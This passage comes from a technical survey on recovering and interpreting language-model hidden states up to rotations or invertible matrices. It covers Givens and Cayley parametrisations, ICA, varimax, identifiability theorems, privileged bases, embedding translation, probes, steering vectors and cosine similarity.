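Storing the 8,386,560 angles of a rotation at width 4,096 takes only about 67 megabytes. Applying one Givens rotation to 100,000 hidden states takes 600,000 operations, so one pass through all the pairs takes about 5 × 10¹², plus the operations needed to choose the angles. The program can rotate up to 2,048 pairs at the same time, as long as no two share a coordinate. A pass takes little computation compared with fitting the ellipsoid. The number of passes the search would need is harder to predict, and so is whether it would end at a good solution.

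Using fewer angles would help only if the rotation had some special structure. Frerix and Bruna prove that approximating a typical orthogonal matrix to a fixed accuracy takes a number of Givens rotations that grows at least as fast as d²/log d, only slightly slower than the full d(d−1)/2. The number can be smaller, growing like d log d, for matrices that are themselves products of relatively few Givens rotations. There is no reason to expect the rotation an outsider needs to have this structure, since it relates the model's coordinates to those that a matrix decomposition happened to produce.

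Restricted products of Givens rotations work well when the goal doesn't require one particular rotation. *ParoQuant* (2025), a quantisation method, rotates only a small set of chosen pairs of coordinates in the weights and applies the inverse to the activations. The rotation only has to make rounding less harmful, and many rotations do that.

*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) uses sparse products of Givens rotations when training models on human preferences. It proves that such a product can turn any vector into any other of the same length. This takes at most d − 1 rotations to bring the vector onto an axis and d − 1 more to reach the target, for a total of 8,190 at width d = 4,096. But so few angles can't produce every rotation, and therefore can't move thousands of vectors independently.

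### Other ways to write a rotation

Three other constructions also guarantee an orthogonal matrix:

| Construction | Matrices it can produce | Approximate cost of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Givens rotations | all rotations | 6d to add one rotation |
| Cayley transform | all rotations except those that reverse some direction | order of d³ for a new matrix |
| Matrix exponential | all rotations | order of d³ for a new matrix |
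| Householder reflections | all rotations and reflections | 4d² to add one reflection |

The Cayley transform and the matrix exponential both start from a skew-symmetric matrix X, whose entries below the diagonal are the negatives of those above it. X has zeros on the diagonal, so it has d(d−1)/2 free numbers, and they can take any values. The Cayley transform is

(I + X)(I − X)⁻¹.

For the cyclic permutation P, X has rows (0, −1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0). Jauch, Hoff and Dunson (2018), in *Random orthogonal matrices and the Cayley transform*, use this form for Bayesian inference and note that I − X is always invertible, so the formula works for every X. Each X also gives a different rotation, which avoids the duplicates that Givens angles produce. But the transform can only approach a half turn, as the entries of X grow without bound.

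The matrix exponential, I + X + X²/2 + X³/6 + …, can produce half turns. With it, the entries of X for P are about 1.21 in size instead of 1. Adding a full turn to X gives the same matrix, so more than one X can again represent the same rotation. A Givens rotation is the special case in which X has only one nonzero pair of entries. *Stochastic Flows and Geometric Optimization on the Orthogonal Group* (2020) notes that programs sometimes use a Cayley transform instead of the exponential.

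A Householder reflection reverses one direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Exchanging two coordinates is one such reflection, and P amounts to two exchanges, so it is the product of two reflections. An even number of reflections gives a rotation and an odd number gives an orthogonal matrix with determinant −1, so products of reflections cover both kinds of orthogonal matrix. Each reflection generally changes every coordinate, whereas a Givens rotation changes only two.

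The Givens form is therefore most useful when the objective takes little computation to update after a change to two coordinates. It loses most of this advantage if a program computes the gradient for the whole matrix at once.

### The angles contain no new information

Because every rotation gives the same logits, an observer can't find the angles by comparing predicted logits with the observed ones. With Shalit and Chechik's method, every angle would fit equally well, so the matrix it returned would depend only on its starting point and its rule for ties. A Bayesian program would return the distribution over rotations that the researcher had assumed at the start.

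Those assumptions can easily be mistaken for results. In one experiment, Pourzanjani and colleagues used a prior distribution that favours angles near zero to estimate a 50 by 3 matrix in which 85% of the entries were zero. The prior moved the estimates of those entries closer to zero, as intended. If a researcher used such a prior on the unknown rotation of a language model's states, the output would also favour some rotations over others, but only because of the prior and the arbitrary coordinates in which the search began.

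An objective can determine the angles only if its value changes when the states rotate. As *DSReg* (2026) points out, a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction is unchanged by any rotation, so an objective that depends only on such a distribution cannot detect the rotation.

No published work appears to apply Givens rotations to hidden states recovered from a model's outputs, but the search covered only preprints and could have missed some. The closest example is *When Shuffling Fails* (2026), which studies attacks on a disguised version of a language model's cache, the intermediate results the model stores while it processes text. Part of the disguise rotates separate pairs of coordinates by secret angles. An attacker who knows one vector before and after this rotation can calculate the angle for every pair in which the vector isn't zero. One known vector is enough because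 the attacker already knows which coordinates are paired, and the pairs don't overlap. This isn't true of the unknown rotation in a model's last layer.

*Privacy from Symmetry* describes a related attack that must find two unknown orthogonal matrices used to disguise a model's weights, given the original weights, which are public. No single Procrustes formula gives both matrices, but the attack still doesn't need Givens angles. It fixes one matrix, solves for the other with a singular value decomposition, then swaps their roles and repeats.

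## Can the rotation be fixed without a reference?

Procrustes alignment needs anchor pairs, which an observer of a black-box model usually doesn't have. Without them, the observer has to assume something about the states. One common assumption is that the states' coordinates are statistically independent along some set of axes. Another is that the states are sparse along some set of axes, with most coordinates near zero. If a random rotation would destroy the assumed property, the observer can search for the axes that restore it. Only a signed permutation, meaning the order and signs of the axes, then remains unknown.

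The search returns the axes that best fit the assumption. These are the model's coordinate axes only if its states happen to align with them.

### Why Gaussian states have no special axes

Suppose the observer has whitened the states, so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one. If the states follow a Gaussian distribution, the probability density at a state x is proportional to

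exp(−‖x‖²/2).

If the probability density of a hidden representation x depends only on the length of x, which rotations preserve, then the coordinates of x have the same distribution along every set of orthogonal axes. No statistic can therefore distinguish one set from another. Anderson and Rubin found the same for mental factors.

Other distributions do have special axes. Suppose each state has two coordinates, and each coordinate is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The four possible states are the corners of a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees moves the corners to (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The new coordinates are still uncorrelated and still have variance one, so we can't distinguish the two versions by whitening. But the new coordinates are no longer independent, because if the first is 1.41, the second must be 0.

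### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates of whitened data as independent as possible. Independence is hard to measure directly, so ICA programs usually search for coordinates that are as far from Gaussian as possible. This works because a rotated coordinate is a weighted sum of the original ones, and sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves.

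Kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution, is one way to measure the distance. In the example, turning the states by an angle θ gives each coordinate a kurtosis of

1 + sin²(2θ).

This equals 1 at θ = 0 degrees and 2 at θ = 45 degrees, so it is furthest from 3 when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees. The four rotations by these angles and the four matching reflections are the eight signed permutations of the plane.

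Nelson and colleagues quote the general result, which Pierre Comon published in 1994. If the data are a linear mixture of independent components, and at most one component is Gaussian, the components are unique up to their order and scale. The result allows only one Gaussian component because rotating two of them with equal variance leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Whitening gives every component a variance of one, which fixes its scale up to sign.

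An observer who has only factored the logits could use ICA without fitting the ellipsoid first. Whitening reduces the unknown invertible matrix to a rotation, and ICA then reduces the rotation to a signed permutation. The observer would not learn the components' original scales.

The result is of little use if the data aren't a mixture of independent components, because then, as Nelson and colleagues point out, a linear map may not be able to make the coordinates independent. RMSNorm makes exact independence almost impossible. The squared coordinates of a normalised state add up to the same number for every prompt, so if the coordinates were independent, each squared coordinate would have to be constant. The square in the example meets this condition, but real hidden states don't. The coordinates could still be close to independent, because this single constraint is weak in thousands of dimensions.

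### Varimax

Factor analysts usually choose a rotation by looking for sparse loadings. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, picks the rotation that maximizes the variance of the squared loadings in each column, summed over all columns. A column's variance is large when it has a few large loadings and many near zero, so each factor affects only a few tests.

Varimax is closely related to ICA. If we apply it to whitened states instead of loadings, the squares in each column average one under every rotation, so maximising their variance is the same as maximising the total kurtosis. For example, if each coordinate is zero 90% of the time and otherwise about 3.16 or −3.16, its kurtosis is 10. Rotating two such independent coordinates by 45 degrees lowers the kurtosis of each to 6.5, so varimax returns the original axes.

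Varimax selects the wrong rotation for the corners of the square. The original coordinates are independent and have a kurtosis of 1, but a 45-degree turn raises the kurtosis to 2, and varimax selects the rotation with the higher kurtosis. It suits coordinates that are usually small and occasionally large.

### Matching order and signs

Varimax still leaves the order and signs of the columns open, which matters to anyone who wants to average many solutions. Poworoznek and colleagues had this problem with thousands of sampled loading matrices, each in its own rotation. Their method, MatchAlign, has three steps:

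- Apply varimax to each sampled matrix.
- Choose one of the results as a reference, called the pivot. They take the matrix whose ratio of largest to smallest singular value is the median.
- Match the columns of every other matrix to the pivot's columns, reordering them and flipping signs where necessary.

For the last step, the program starts with the longest column and compares it with each pivot column and its negative. It takes the closest match and removes that pivot column from the list, so that two factors can't match the same one, before moving to the next column. With 25 factors, this takes 650 comparisons for each matrix, whereas an exhaustive search would have to try about 5 × 10³² signed permutations. The shortcut doesn't always find the best overall match.

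In simulations, MatchAlign was often about 10 times faster than an earlier approximate method for 5 or 10 factors, and about 100 times faster for 25 or 50. To measure accuracy, Poworoznek and colleagues averaged the aligned matrices and checked how well the average reproduced the covariances between variables. MatchAlign had a smaller error than the approximate method in seven of eight settings. A slower, exact method was usually the most accurate, but they could run it only with 10 factors or fewer. MatchAlign's error was at most about a third larger than the lowest error in six settings, and around three times as large in the other two, which had five factors and sparse loadings.

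In another application, MatchAlign took about 16 seconds to align samples from a 25-factor model of 107 chemicals measured in 4,468 people. The approximate method misaligned some of the samples, and its error was about 20 times higher.

These tests measure whether the samples agree with one another. They can't show that varimax found the right axes, because rotating all the samples together would leave the covariances unchanged.

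### Consistent representations and true factors

Nelson and colleagues name these two goals. A representation is statistically identifiable if training the model again produces the same representation, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if the representation also matches real factors behind the data, such as the position of an object in a picture.

Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship illustrates the difference. With enough data, everyone who fits the line gets the same slope, so the slope is statistically identifiable. But the fitted line doesn't recover the curve that produced the data.

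Their first theorem is about statistical identifiability in the earlier layers of a network, which Roeder and colleagues' result doesn't cover. Split a network into a part f, which computes the inner representation, and a part g, which turns it into outputs. Suppose a second network with parts f′ and g′ gives the same outputs. If g′ never sends two different representations to the same output, we can reverse it, so applying g to the first network's representation and then reversing g′ gives the second network's representation.

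Now suppose that neither g nor g′ stretches or shrinks small distances by more than a factor of 1 + L. The combined map then changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². A map that nearly preserves distances must be close to one that preserves them exactly, which is a rigid motion. Nelson and colleagues prove that the two representations agree up to a rigid motion with an error of at most

c √(2L + L²) Δ,

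where Δ is the largest distance between two representations and c depends only on the width. The proof also requires g and g′ to be smooth and the representations to fill a region without holes or dents.

The bound is 0 when L = 0, but it rises quickly as L grows. For width 3, c is about 18.8, so the bound is smaller than Δ only if the later layers change distances by less than about 0.14%. For larger widths, c is at least as large. The theorem gives a reason why inner layers might agree, but it doesn't give a useful guarantee for a real network.

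Applying the work of Nelson and colleagues to language models requires an extra step. They treat the last hidden state as the output, but two models with equal probabilities have last hidden states that agree only up to an invertible matrix, which may stretch distances. One could use the centred logits instead, since these agree exactly, but the bound L would then have to include any stretching by the output matrix.

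Nelson and colleagues tested the prediction on autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. These compressed each picture of a handwritten digit to two numbers. They controlled how much the second half of the network could distort distances, and trained pairs of autoencoders from different starting weights. As the distortion decreased, the error after the best rigid alignment fell towards zero, although the reconstructions weren't perfect.

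### Does ICA make training runs agree?

In a second theorem, Nelson and colleagues show that ICA still works when two representations differ slightly. If the representations match up to an invertible matrix with error ε, then after whitening and ICA they match up to a signed permutation with error at most Kε + K′ε².

The theorem assumes that ICA's objective has a clear best rotation, unique up to signed permutations, but it doesn't require perfectly independent components. Gaussian states would fail this condition, because the objective would be the same in every direction. The theorem's constants grow when the states barely vary in some direction, since whitening magnifies any error there. They would be very large for GPT-2 Small, which has 11 weakly used dimensions.

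Nelson and colleagues then measured how well ICA works on pairs of trained models. The pairs were two training runs of the language model Pythia 160M, two pairs of masked autoencoders, which fill in hidden parts of images, and two runs of ResNet-18, an image classifier. They aligned the representations of each pair in four ways and divided the average remaining distance by the largest distance between any two representations:

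| Models | Signed permutation | Rigid motion and scale | Any linear map | ICA | Gap closed by ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 40% |

The rigid and linear maps used the known pairing of the inputs. ICA found its axes in each model separately and used the pairing only to match their order and signs. The last column gives ICA's improvement over the signed permutation as a share of the rigid motion's improvement over the signed permutation.

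For the language model, ICA only lowered the error from 0.219 to 0.202, so it found some common structure but left most of the rotation unresolved. The linear alignment of the two Pythia models has about three times the error of the masked autoencoders' alignment, though Nelson and colleagues call it excellent. They computed all these errors on the data they used to fit the maps, which makes the linear map in particular look better than it would on new texts.

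The Pythia test used the last hidden states, so it is relevant to Roeder and colleagues' theorem and to ICA, but it doesn't test the theorem about earlier layers.

A third theorem assumes that the data come from independent, non-Gaussian factors through a process that nearly preserves distances. If an autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly, applying ICA to its representation recovers those factors approximately, up to a signed permutation. In tests on four sets of images with known factors, an ordinary autoencoder's average score for keeping the factors separate was 0.39 without ICA and 0.65 with it. The best of three specialised methods scored 0.59. The theorem doesn't apply to language models that predict the next token, because they don't reconstruct their input.

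### Do language models prefer their own axes?

If a model's states are unusual along its own coordinate axes, ICA or varimax might find those axes, which researchers call a privileged basis. A transformer's design gives little reason to expect one in the residual stream, because a rotated copy of the model has the same outputs. But training might favour some rotations over others.

The main suspected cause is Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately. A rotation mixes the weights, so it changes Adam's updates. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trained networks less well when all their weights were randomly rotated together, and that rotating each layer's weights separately did less harm.

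Adam also seems to cause the outliers that make models hard to quantise. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces a version of Adam that does part of its calculation in rotated coordinates. Training with it greatly reduced the kurtosis of the hidden states and almost eliminated the outliers. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), deleting the outlier coordinates significantly worsens a model's performance, so they aren't just noise.

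Liu and colleagues found that a random rotation removes the high kurtosis, so an observer who searches for directions of high kurtosis should be led towards the outlier axes. But finding a few axes would leave most of the rotation undetermined. If the search fixed 10 of 4,096 axes and the states looked Gaussian in all other directions, 8,345,655 of the rotation's 8,386,560 free numbers would still be unknown.

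De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether different models share their axes. They compared the hidden states of Pythia 160M with those of other models on 627 sentences, at four depths. They used some of the sentences to match each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of the other, then measured the correlation on the rest. They repeated this after rotating one model's states at random.

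The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with random ones, a small difference that appeared in all 12 pairs of models. Two Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point had a higher correlation, 0.30, but a rotation reduced it by about as much as in the other pairs.

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that made the coordinates match best. This rotation gave much higher correlations than the original axes did for every model, so they call those axes "partially canonical". Most of what the models have in common doesn't lie along individual coordinates.

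The preference for the original axes develops mainly during training. For Pythia models of five sizes, the average difference between original and random axes was 0.003 before training, which could be chance, and 0.014 at the end. The largest increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps. De Varda and colleagues suggest the Adam optimizer as one possible cause, but they didn't test this by training models with other optimizers.

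They found a similar preference when comparing coordinates with features of language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. Across five kinds of features, the average correlation was between 0.018 and 0.054 higher with the original axes than with random ones. Simple linear predictors of these features also used fewer coordinates in the original basis. Since varimax rotates towards sparse loadings, this gives some reason to hope it would move towards the original axes, though an outsider would first need labels for the features.

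A privileged direction doesn't have to be a coordinate axis. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) studies one such direction, the row of the output matrix for the token the model currently predicts. This direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions in which the states vary most, so methods based only on variance largely miss it. It also changes from one prediction to the next, so it can't serve as a fixed axis.

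### More features than dimensions

ICA finds at most d components in a d-dimensional space. Many researchers think language models represent more than d features by giving them directions that aren't perpendicular, an idea called superposition.

Suppose a model of width 2 has three features, each usually absent, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. No rotation or other invertible matrix can place all three directions on the two axes, so whichever axes ICA returned, at least one feature would be spread over both coordinates.

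Sparse autoencoders are designed for this situation. They represent each state as a sum of a few directions from a list that is usually much longer than d, and these directions need not line up with any axes.

A sparse autoencoder can be trained without knowing the rotation. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for using many features. Rotating all the states and all the directions together changes neither quantity. Someone who has the states up to a rotation could therefore find the same features, active on the same texts, with their directions rotated. If the states are known only up to an invertible matrix, the squared error changes, so training may produce different features.

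### Alignment without pairs

The observer could also try to match the shape of one model's set of states to another's, without knowing which states correspond. If a cloud of points is irregular enough, only one rotation will align it with a matching cloud. Gaussian clouds with equal variance in every direction would again match under every rotation.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used this idea to translate text embeddings, the vectors that a program assigns to whole passages of text. They imagined an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings but has neither the texts nor the program that produced them. The attacker can, however, run a second embedding program on any text.

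Their method, vec2vec, trains neural networks to translate between the two spaces in both directions. The training has several goals:

- Another network, trained as a detector, should be unable to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones.
- Translating a vector to the other space and back should return the original.
- The dot products between vectors should stay about the same.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million embeddings from each program, made from different texts. They tested it on batches of 8,192 texts by checking whether each translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any other in the batch. In the 14 hardest translations, which were between programs built on different types of language model, leaving the vectors unchanged almost never gave the right match, but vec2vec did so 82% to 100% of the time. For the other six translations, leaving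 the vectors unchanged worked at least 99% of the time.

The translations were recognisable but not exact. In the 14 hard cases, their average cosine with the correct vectors was between 0.74 and 0.87. A high cosine alone is weak evidence of a good translation here. In one case, a standard matching method reached 0.85, close to vec2vec's 0.87, but almost never picked out the correct text.

The method did much worse on unfamiliar material. On medical records, it found the right match in 1% to 60% of the hard cases. When one program was CLIP, which handles both images and text, the figure ranged from 0% to 72%. The method also needed a lot of data. For one pair of programs, accuracy was 92% with a million embeddings from the first program, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

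*mini-vec2vec* (2025) addresses the same problem with linear transformations, which are closer than vec2vec's nonlinear networks to the rotation an outsider is looking for.

An observer of a black-box language model has an advantage over Jha and colleagues' attacker, because the observer wrote the prompts and can run them through an open model to get known pairs. With or without known pairs, the translated states end up in the second model's coordinates. Alignment without pairs therefore still needs a reference, but it uses a second model and many more examples instead of anchor pairs.

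### Do the axes belong to the model or to the method?

ICA and varimax always return some set of axes, even for Gaussian data, where random variation in the sample determines them. A sceptic could object that the axes depend more on the researcher's choice of method than on the model.

In the three-token model, the search over angles showed that the sum of absolute values is smallest for the original rows, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). But the varimax score rises from 0.44 to 0.56 when those rows are turned by 45 degrees to (0.71, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 0). Both methods are meant to find sparse matrices, and we can't tell from the logits which result is right.

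One reply is that separately trained models agree on some axes. If ICA's axes came only from accidents in the sample, ICA shouldn't have brought the two Pythia models closer together than the best signed permutation of their original coordinates did. De Varda and colleagues' result is useful because they compared the original axes without ICA or varimax.

Finding the same axes across runs is strong evidence that they didn't arise by chance, but weaker evidence that they aren't an artifact of ICA. If one model's states were an exact rotated copy of another's, ICA would return matching axes for both because the two clouds of points have the same shape. This would happen even if those axes had no special role in either model's calculations.

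Nelson and colleagues used a masked autoencoder's representations of microscope images to predict whether cells had a particular gene disrupted, and tested the predictions on new batches of images. For all six genes, the predictions were most accurate after whitening and ICA. Replacing ICA with a random rotation lowered the AUROC by 0.023 to 0.043. The ICA axes were therefore more useful than arbitrary ones, at least for a predictor built from decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and so benefit from well-chosen axes.

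Researchers could use an open language model to test directly whether ICA or varimax recovers the model's own axes. They would apply a random rotation to its last hidden states, run either method on the rotated states alone, and count how many of the original axes it recovered.

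## Which claims about representations survive the ambiguity?

An observer can evaluate many claims about hidden states without knowing the model's own axes. A claim survives the ambiguity if it has the same truth value in every coordinate system the observer can't rule out.

| Property | Any invertible matrix | Orthogonal | Signed permutation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits and probabilities | yes | yes | yes | the change in W cancels the change in h |
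| Rank of a set of states | yes | yes | yes | independent directions stay independent |
| Linear separability | yes | yes | yes | the dividing plane moves with the states |
| Parallel differences, midpoints | yes | yes | yes | a matrix maps equal steps to equal steps |
| Lengths | no | yes | yes | stretching changes them, but rotation doesn't |
| Angles and cosines | no | yes | yes | shearing changes them, but rotation doesn't |
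| Distances and nearest neighbours | no | yes | yes | stretching can bring a different point closest |
| Variances of the principal components | no | yes | yes | rotation turns the cloud of states without reshaping it |
| What a single coordinate responds to | no | no | yes | rotation mixes coordinates, but a signed permutation only moves or flips them |
| Sparsity | no | no | yes | mixing coordinates fills in the zeros |

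A "no" means that some transformations in the set change the property. Others may preserve it: doubling every coordinate changes lengths but not angles.

An observer who has only factored the outputs can make claims about the first four properties. Fitting the ellipsoid as well allows claims about the next four. Claims about single coordinates or sparsity also require knowing the right axes.

The rows of the output matrix W are a partial exception. An observer who sees only probabilities doesn't know the average row, so the lengths of the rows and the angles between them remain unknown even after the ellipsoid method. The differences between rows don't depend on the average, so the method does recover their lengths and the angles between them.

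### When the weights are public

A researcher who has the weights can calculate every property in the table, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the ambiguity still matters. If a change to the weights alters a measured quantity but leaves every output the same, that quantity is a property of the particular set of weights, not of the function the model computes.

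In basic attention, the weight one token gives another depends on the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Multiplying all the keys by an invertible matrix and all the queries by the inverse of its transpose leaves these dot products unchanged, but it can change the cosine between two keys. Even with rotary embeddings, one can still multiply a rotated pair of coordinates by a constant in the keys and divide it by the same constant in the queries.

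KeyDiff saves memory by using the cosines between keys to decide which ones to delete. These cosines can differ between two models with identical outputs, so KeyDiff could delete different tokens in each. Yao and colleagues dispute that the cosines explain what the model computes, but not that KeyDiff works in practice.

Yao and colleagues accept that training produced one particular set of weights and that the geometry of those weights is worth studying, but they want evidence from several training runs before anyone generalises from it. De Varda and colleagues provided such evidence by comparing coordinate axes, and they found only a small preference for the original axes.

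An invertible matrix can change the result of an analysis even when one of its steps is unaffected. Canonical correlations do not change under any invertible matrix, but a common version called SVCCA first discards the directions in which the states vary least, and stretching the states can change which directions those are. Roeder and colleagues also reduced GPT-2's states to principal components before correlating them, so an outsider who repeated their analysis on states recovered up to an invertible matrix could get different numbers.

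### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe predicts a property of a text from the dot product of the text's hidden state and a weight vector. Researchers add a steering vector to a hidden state to change the model's behaviour. The weight vector and the steering vector both have d entries, but they transform differently.

Suppose the observer has G⁻¹h instead of h. A probe with weights p must become Gᵀp, because

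(Gᵀp) · (G⁻¹h) = p · h.

A steering vector v must become G⁻¹v, because G⁻¹(h + v) = G⁻¹h + G⁻¹v. The rows of the output matrix transform the same way as probes.

In the three-token example, G has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). The vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 1) if it is a probe and (0.5, 0) if it is a steering vector. If the observer steered with the transformed probe, adding (2, 1) to G⁻¹h would have the same effect as adding (5, 1) to h, which is a different direction from (1, 0). With an orthogonal matrix R, the inverse is the transpose, so probes and steering vectors transform in the same way, and steering with the transformed probe would have the same effect as adding (1, 0) to h.

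Yao and colleagues point out that researchers often compare the two kinds of vector by their cosine or use probe weights for steering. Both practices assume that lengths and angles in the chosen coordinates are meaningful.

Deleting a direction from a state has a similar problem. In the original coordinates, deleting the direction (1, 0) from h = (2, 1) leaves (0, 1). In the altered coordinates, h becomes (0.5, 1) and the direction still lies along the first axis, so deleting it again leaves (0, 1). But these coordinates correspond to the original state (1, 1), because G changes which directions are perpendicular.

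How researchers train a probe also matters. Suppose a probe minimises the squared error on two texts with states (2, 1) and (1, −2) and labels 1 and −1. The best weights are (0.2, 0.6) in the original coordinates and (0.4, 0.8) in the altered ones. Both probes fit the labels exactly and give a score of 0.2 to a new text whose original state is (4, −1).

Many probes also have a penalty on the squared length of the weights, to prevent overfitting. If we add this penalty to the error, the probe in the original coordinates has weights of about (0.17, 0.50) and gives the new text a score of 0.17. The probe in the altered coordinates has weights of about (0.10, 0.54) and gives the same text a score of −0.29, so the two probes put it in opposite classes.

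The penalty favours short weight vectors, and G changes which vectors are short. A rotation preserves their lengths, so regularised probes trained on states known up to a rotation make the same predictions as probes trained on the originals. Leaving out the penalty doesn't always stop the predictions from depending on G. With fewer labelled texts than coordinates, many probes fit the labels perfectly, and software that returns the one with the shortest weight vector has the same preference as the penalty.

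Steering vectors can be ambiguous even when the coordinates are known. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many different vectors added at one layer have equivalent effects on behaviour, because the later layers barely respond to changes in many directions. A vector that steers behaviour therefore isn't necessarily the one the model uses.

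### The all-or-none theorem

The table compares versions of one model whose hidden states differ only by a linear transformation. *All or None* examines which linear properties are common to all models with the same outputs, including those whose hidden states differ in other ways.

Its main example involves appending a question, such as "Is the text written in English?", to a text. Let h(s) be the hidden state after the text s, and h(sq) the state after the text and the question q. The model represents the question linearly if a single matrix A and a single vector a satisfy

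h(sq) = A h(s) + a

for every text s. The full definition requires this only in a chosen set of directions, such as those that distinguish the possible answers.

The theorem requires that the directions that distinguish the answers lie in the part of the space where token differences affect the outputs, and that the directions A uses from h(s) lie in the part where hidden states lie. If both conditions hold, either every model with these outputs represents the question linearly or none does. The diversity condition guarantees both conditions.

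The proof is short if both models have the same width and satisfy the diversity condition. The second model's state after any text is then G⁻¹ times the first model's, for some invertible matrix G. Multiplying the equation above by G⁻¹ gives

G⁻¹h(sq) = (G⁻¹AG)(G⁻¹h(s)) + G⁻¹a.

The second model therefore represents the question linearly too, with the matrix G⁻¹AG and the vector G⁻¹a.

Linear probing follows from this. Let u be the row of W for *yes* minus the row for *no*. After the question, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

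u · h(sq) = (Aᵀu) · h(s) + u · a.

A probe with weights Aᵀu and constant term u · a can predict the model's answer from the model's state before it processes the question.

For example, let *yes* and *no* have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so u = (1, −1). Suppose A swaps the two coordinates and a = (2, 0). Two texts with states (2, 1) and (1, −2) then have states (3, 2) and (0, 1) after the question. The log-ratios are 1 and −1, so if we consider only these two answers, *yes* has probability 0.73 for the first text and 0.27 for the second.

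The probe, with weights (−1, 1) and constant 2, gives the same log-ratios from the states before the question. In the altered model, those states are (0.5, 1) and (1.5, −2), and the probe's weights become Gᵀ(−1, 1) = (−2, 0). With the same constant, it again gives 1 and −1.

The property can fail to carry over if A depends on a part of the state that doesn't affect the next token. Suppose the second coordinate of h(s) has no effect on the token right after s, but determines the answer to the question. For three texts, this coordinate is 1, 2 and 3, and the log-ratios after the question are also 1, 2 and 3. Another model could have 1, 5 and 2 in that coordinate and still give the same log-ratios, because it computes a new state after processing the question. If the rest of the state is the same for all three texts, no linear probe on the second model's states could predict the log-ratios.

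*All or None* also explains why equivalent models share some parallel differences. If the difference between the rows for *easy* and *easiest* is parallel to the difference between those for *lucky* and *luckiest*, then after every text, the log-ratio of the first pair's probabilities is the same fixed multiple of the log-ratio of the second pair's. The converse holds within the directions that affect the outputs. An outsider can therefore test for this parallelism from probabilities alone.

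The theorem doesn't prove that any particular property holds in real models. It also applies only when models' outputs are exactly equal, so it doesn't cover approximate copies such as the image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained by minimising KL divergence.

### Cosine similarity

Researchers and engineers often use cosines to measure how similar two items are. As we saw earlier, an invertible matrix can change a cosine from 0 to −0.45 without changing any output. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, study this problem in recommender systems.

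A simple recommender gives each user and each item, such as a film, a vector, and predicts the user's interest in the item from their dot product. The table of predictions is a product of two matrices, like Q = WH for a language model. Stretching a coordinate in all the item vectors and shrinking it by the same factor in all the user vectors therefore leaves every prediction unchanged.

To prevent overfitting, training usually adds a penalty for large numbers. Steck and colleagues compare two versions:

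- The first penalises the product of the two learned matrices. Stretching doesn't change the product, so the item cosines are arbitrary.
- The second penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately. This leaves only rotations free, so the cosines are unique.

The second penalty removes the freedom to stretch. For example, suppose a user and an item each have a single number, and the two must multiply to 4. The sum of their squares is 8 if both are 2, but 17 if they are 1 and 4, so training moves toward the balanced pair.

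With the first penalty and as many coordinates as items, one choice of stretching makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. Judged by cosine, no two items then appear similar, but the recommendations do not change.

Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, with vectors of 50 coordinates. The cosines between items looked very different when plotted under three reasonable choices of stretching. They claim that the second penalty gives a unique measure of similarity, but not that it gives the best one. They expect similar problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties, but their proofs cover only linear models.

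*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) responds that the problem comes from the training, not the cosine. If training requires every item vector to have length one, stretching usually breaks that requirement. Scaling the vectors to length one after training doesn't help, because any stretching has already changed their directions.

Bouhsine's proof that this constraint rules out all stretching has a gap, because stretching one coordinate and shrinking another can leave a vector's length unchanged. For example, the item vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have a cosine of −0.28. Multiplying the first coordinate by about 1.41 and the second by about 0.66 keeps both lengths at one but changes the cosine to 0.44.

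The proof requires the items to be in general position, as the ellipsoid method does. With enough varied items, fixed lengths determine the cosines. The same reasoning supports using cosines between the last hidden states of a model with RMSNorm, as long as they are taken before the learned gain is applied.

### Choosing an inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) instead choose the inner product, the rule for calculating lengths and angles, so that results depend less on the arbitrary choice of coordinates. They want concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, to have perpendicular directions.

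*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes their method as a change of coordinates that multiplies the token rows by an invertible matrix and the hidden states by the inverse of its transpose. The logits stay the same, apart from a common shift. The usual choice of matrix whitens the rows. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the rows across the vocabulary, the inner product of two token differences u and v is

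uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

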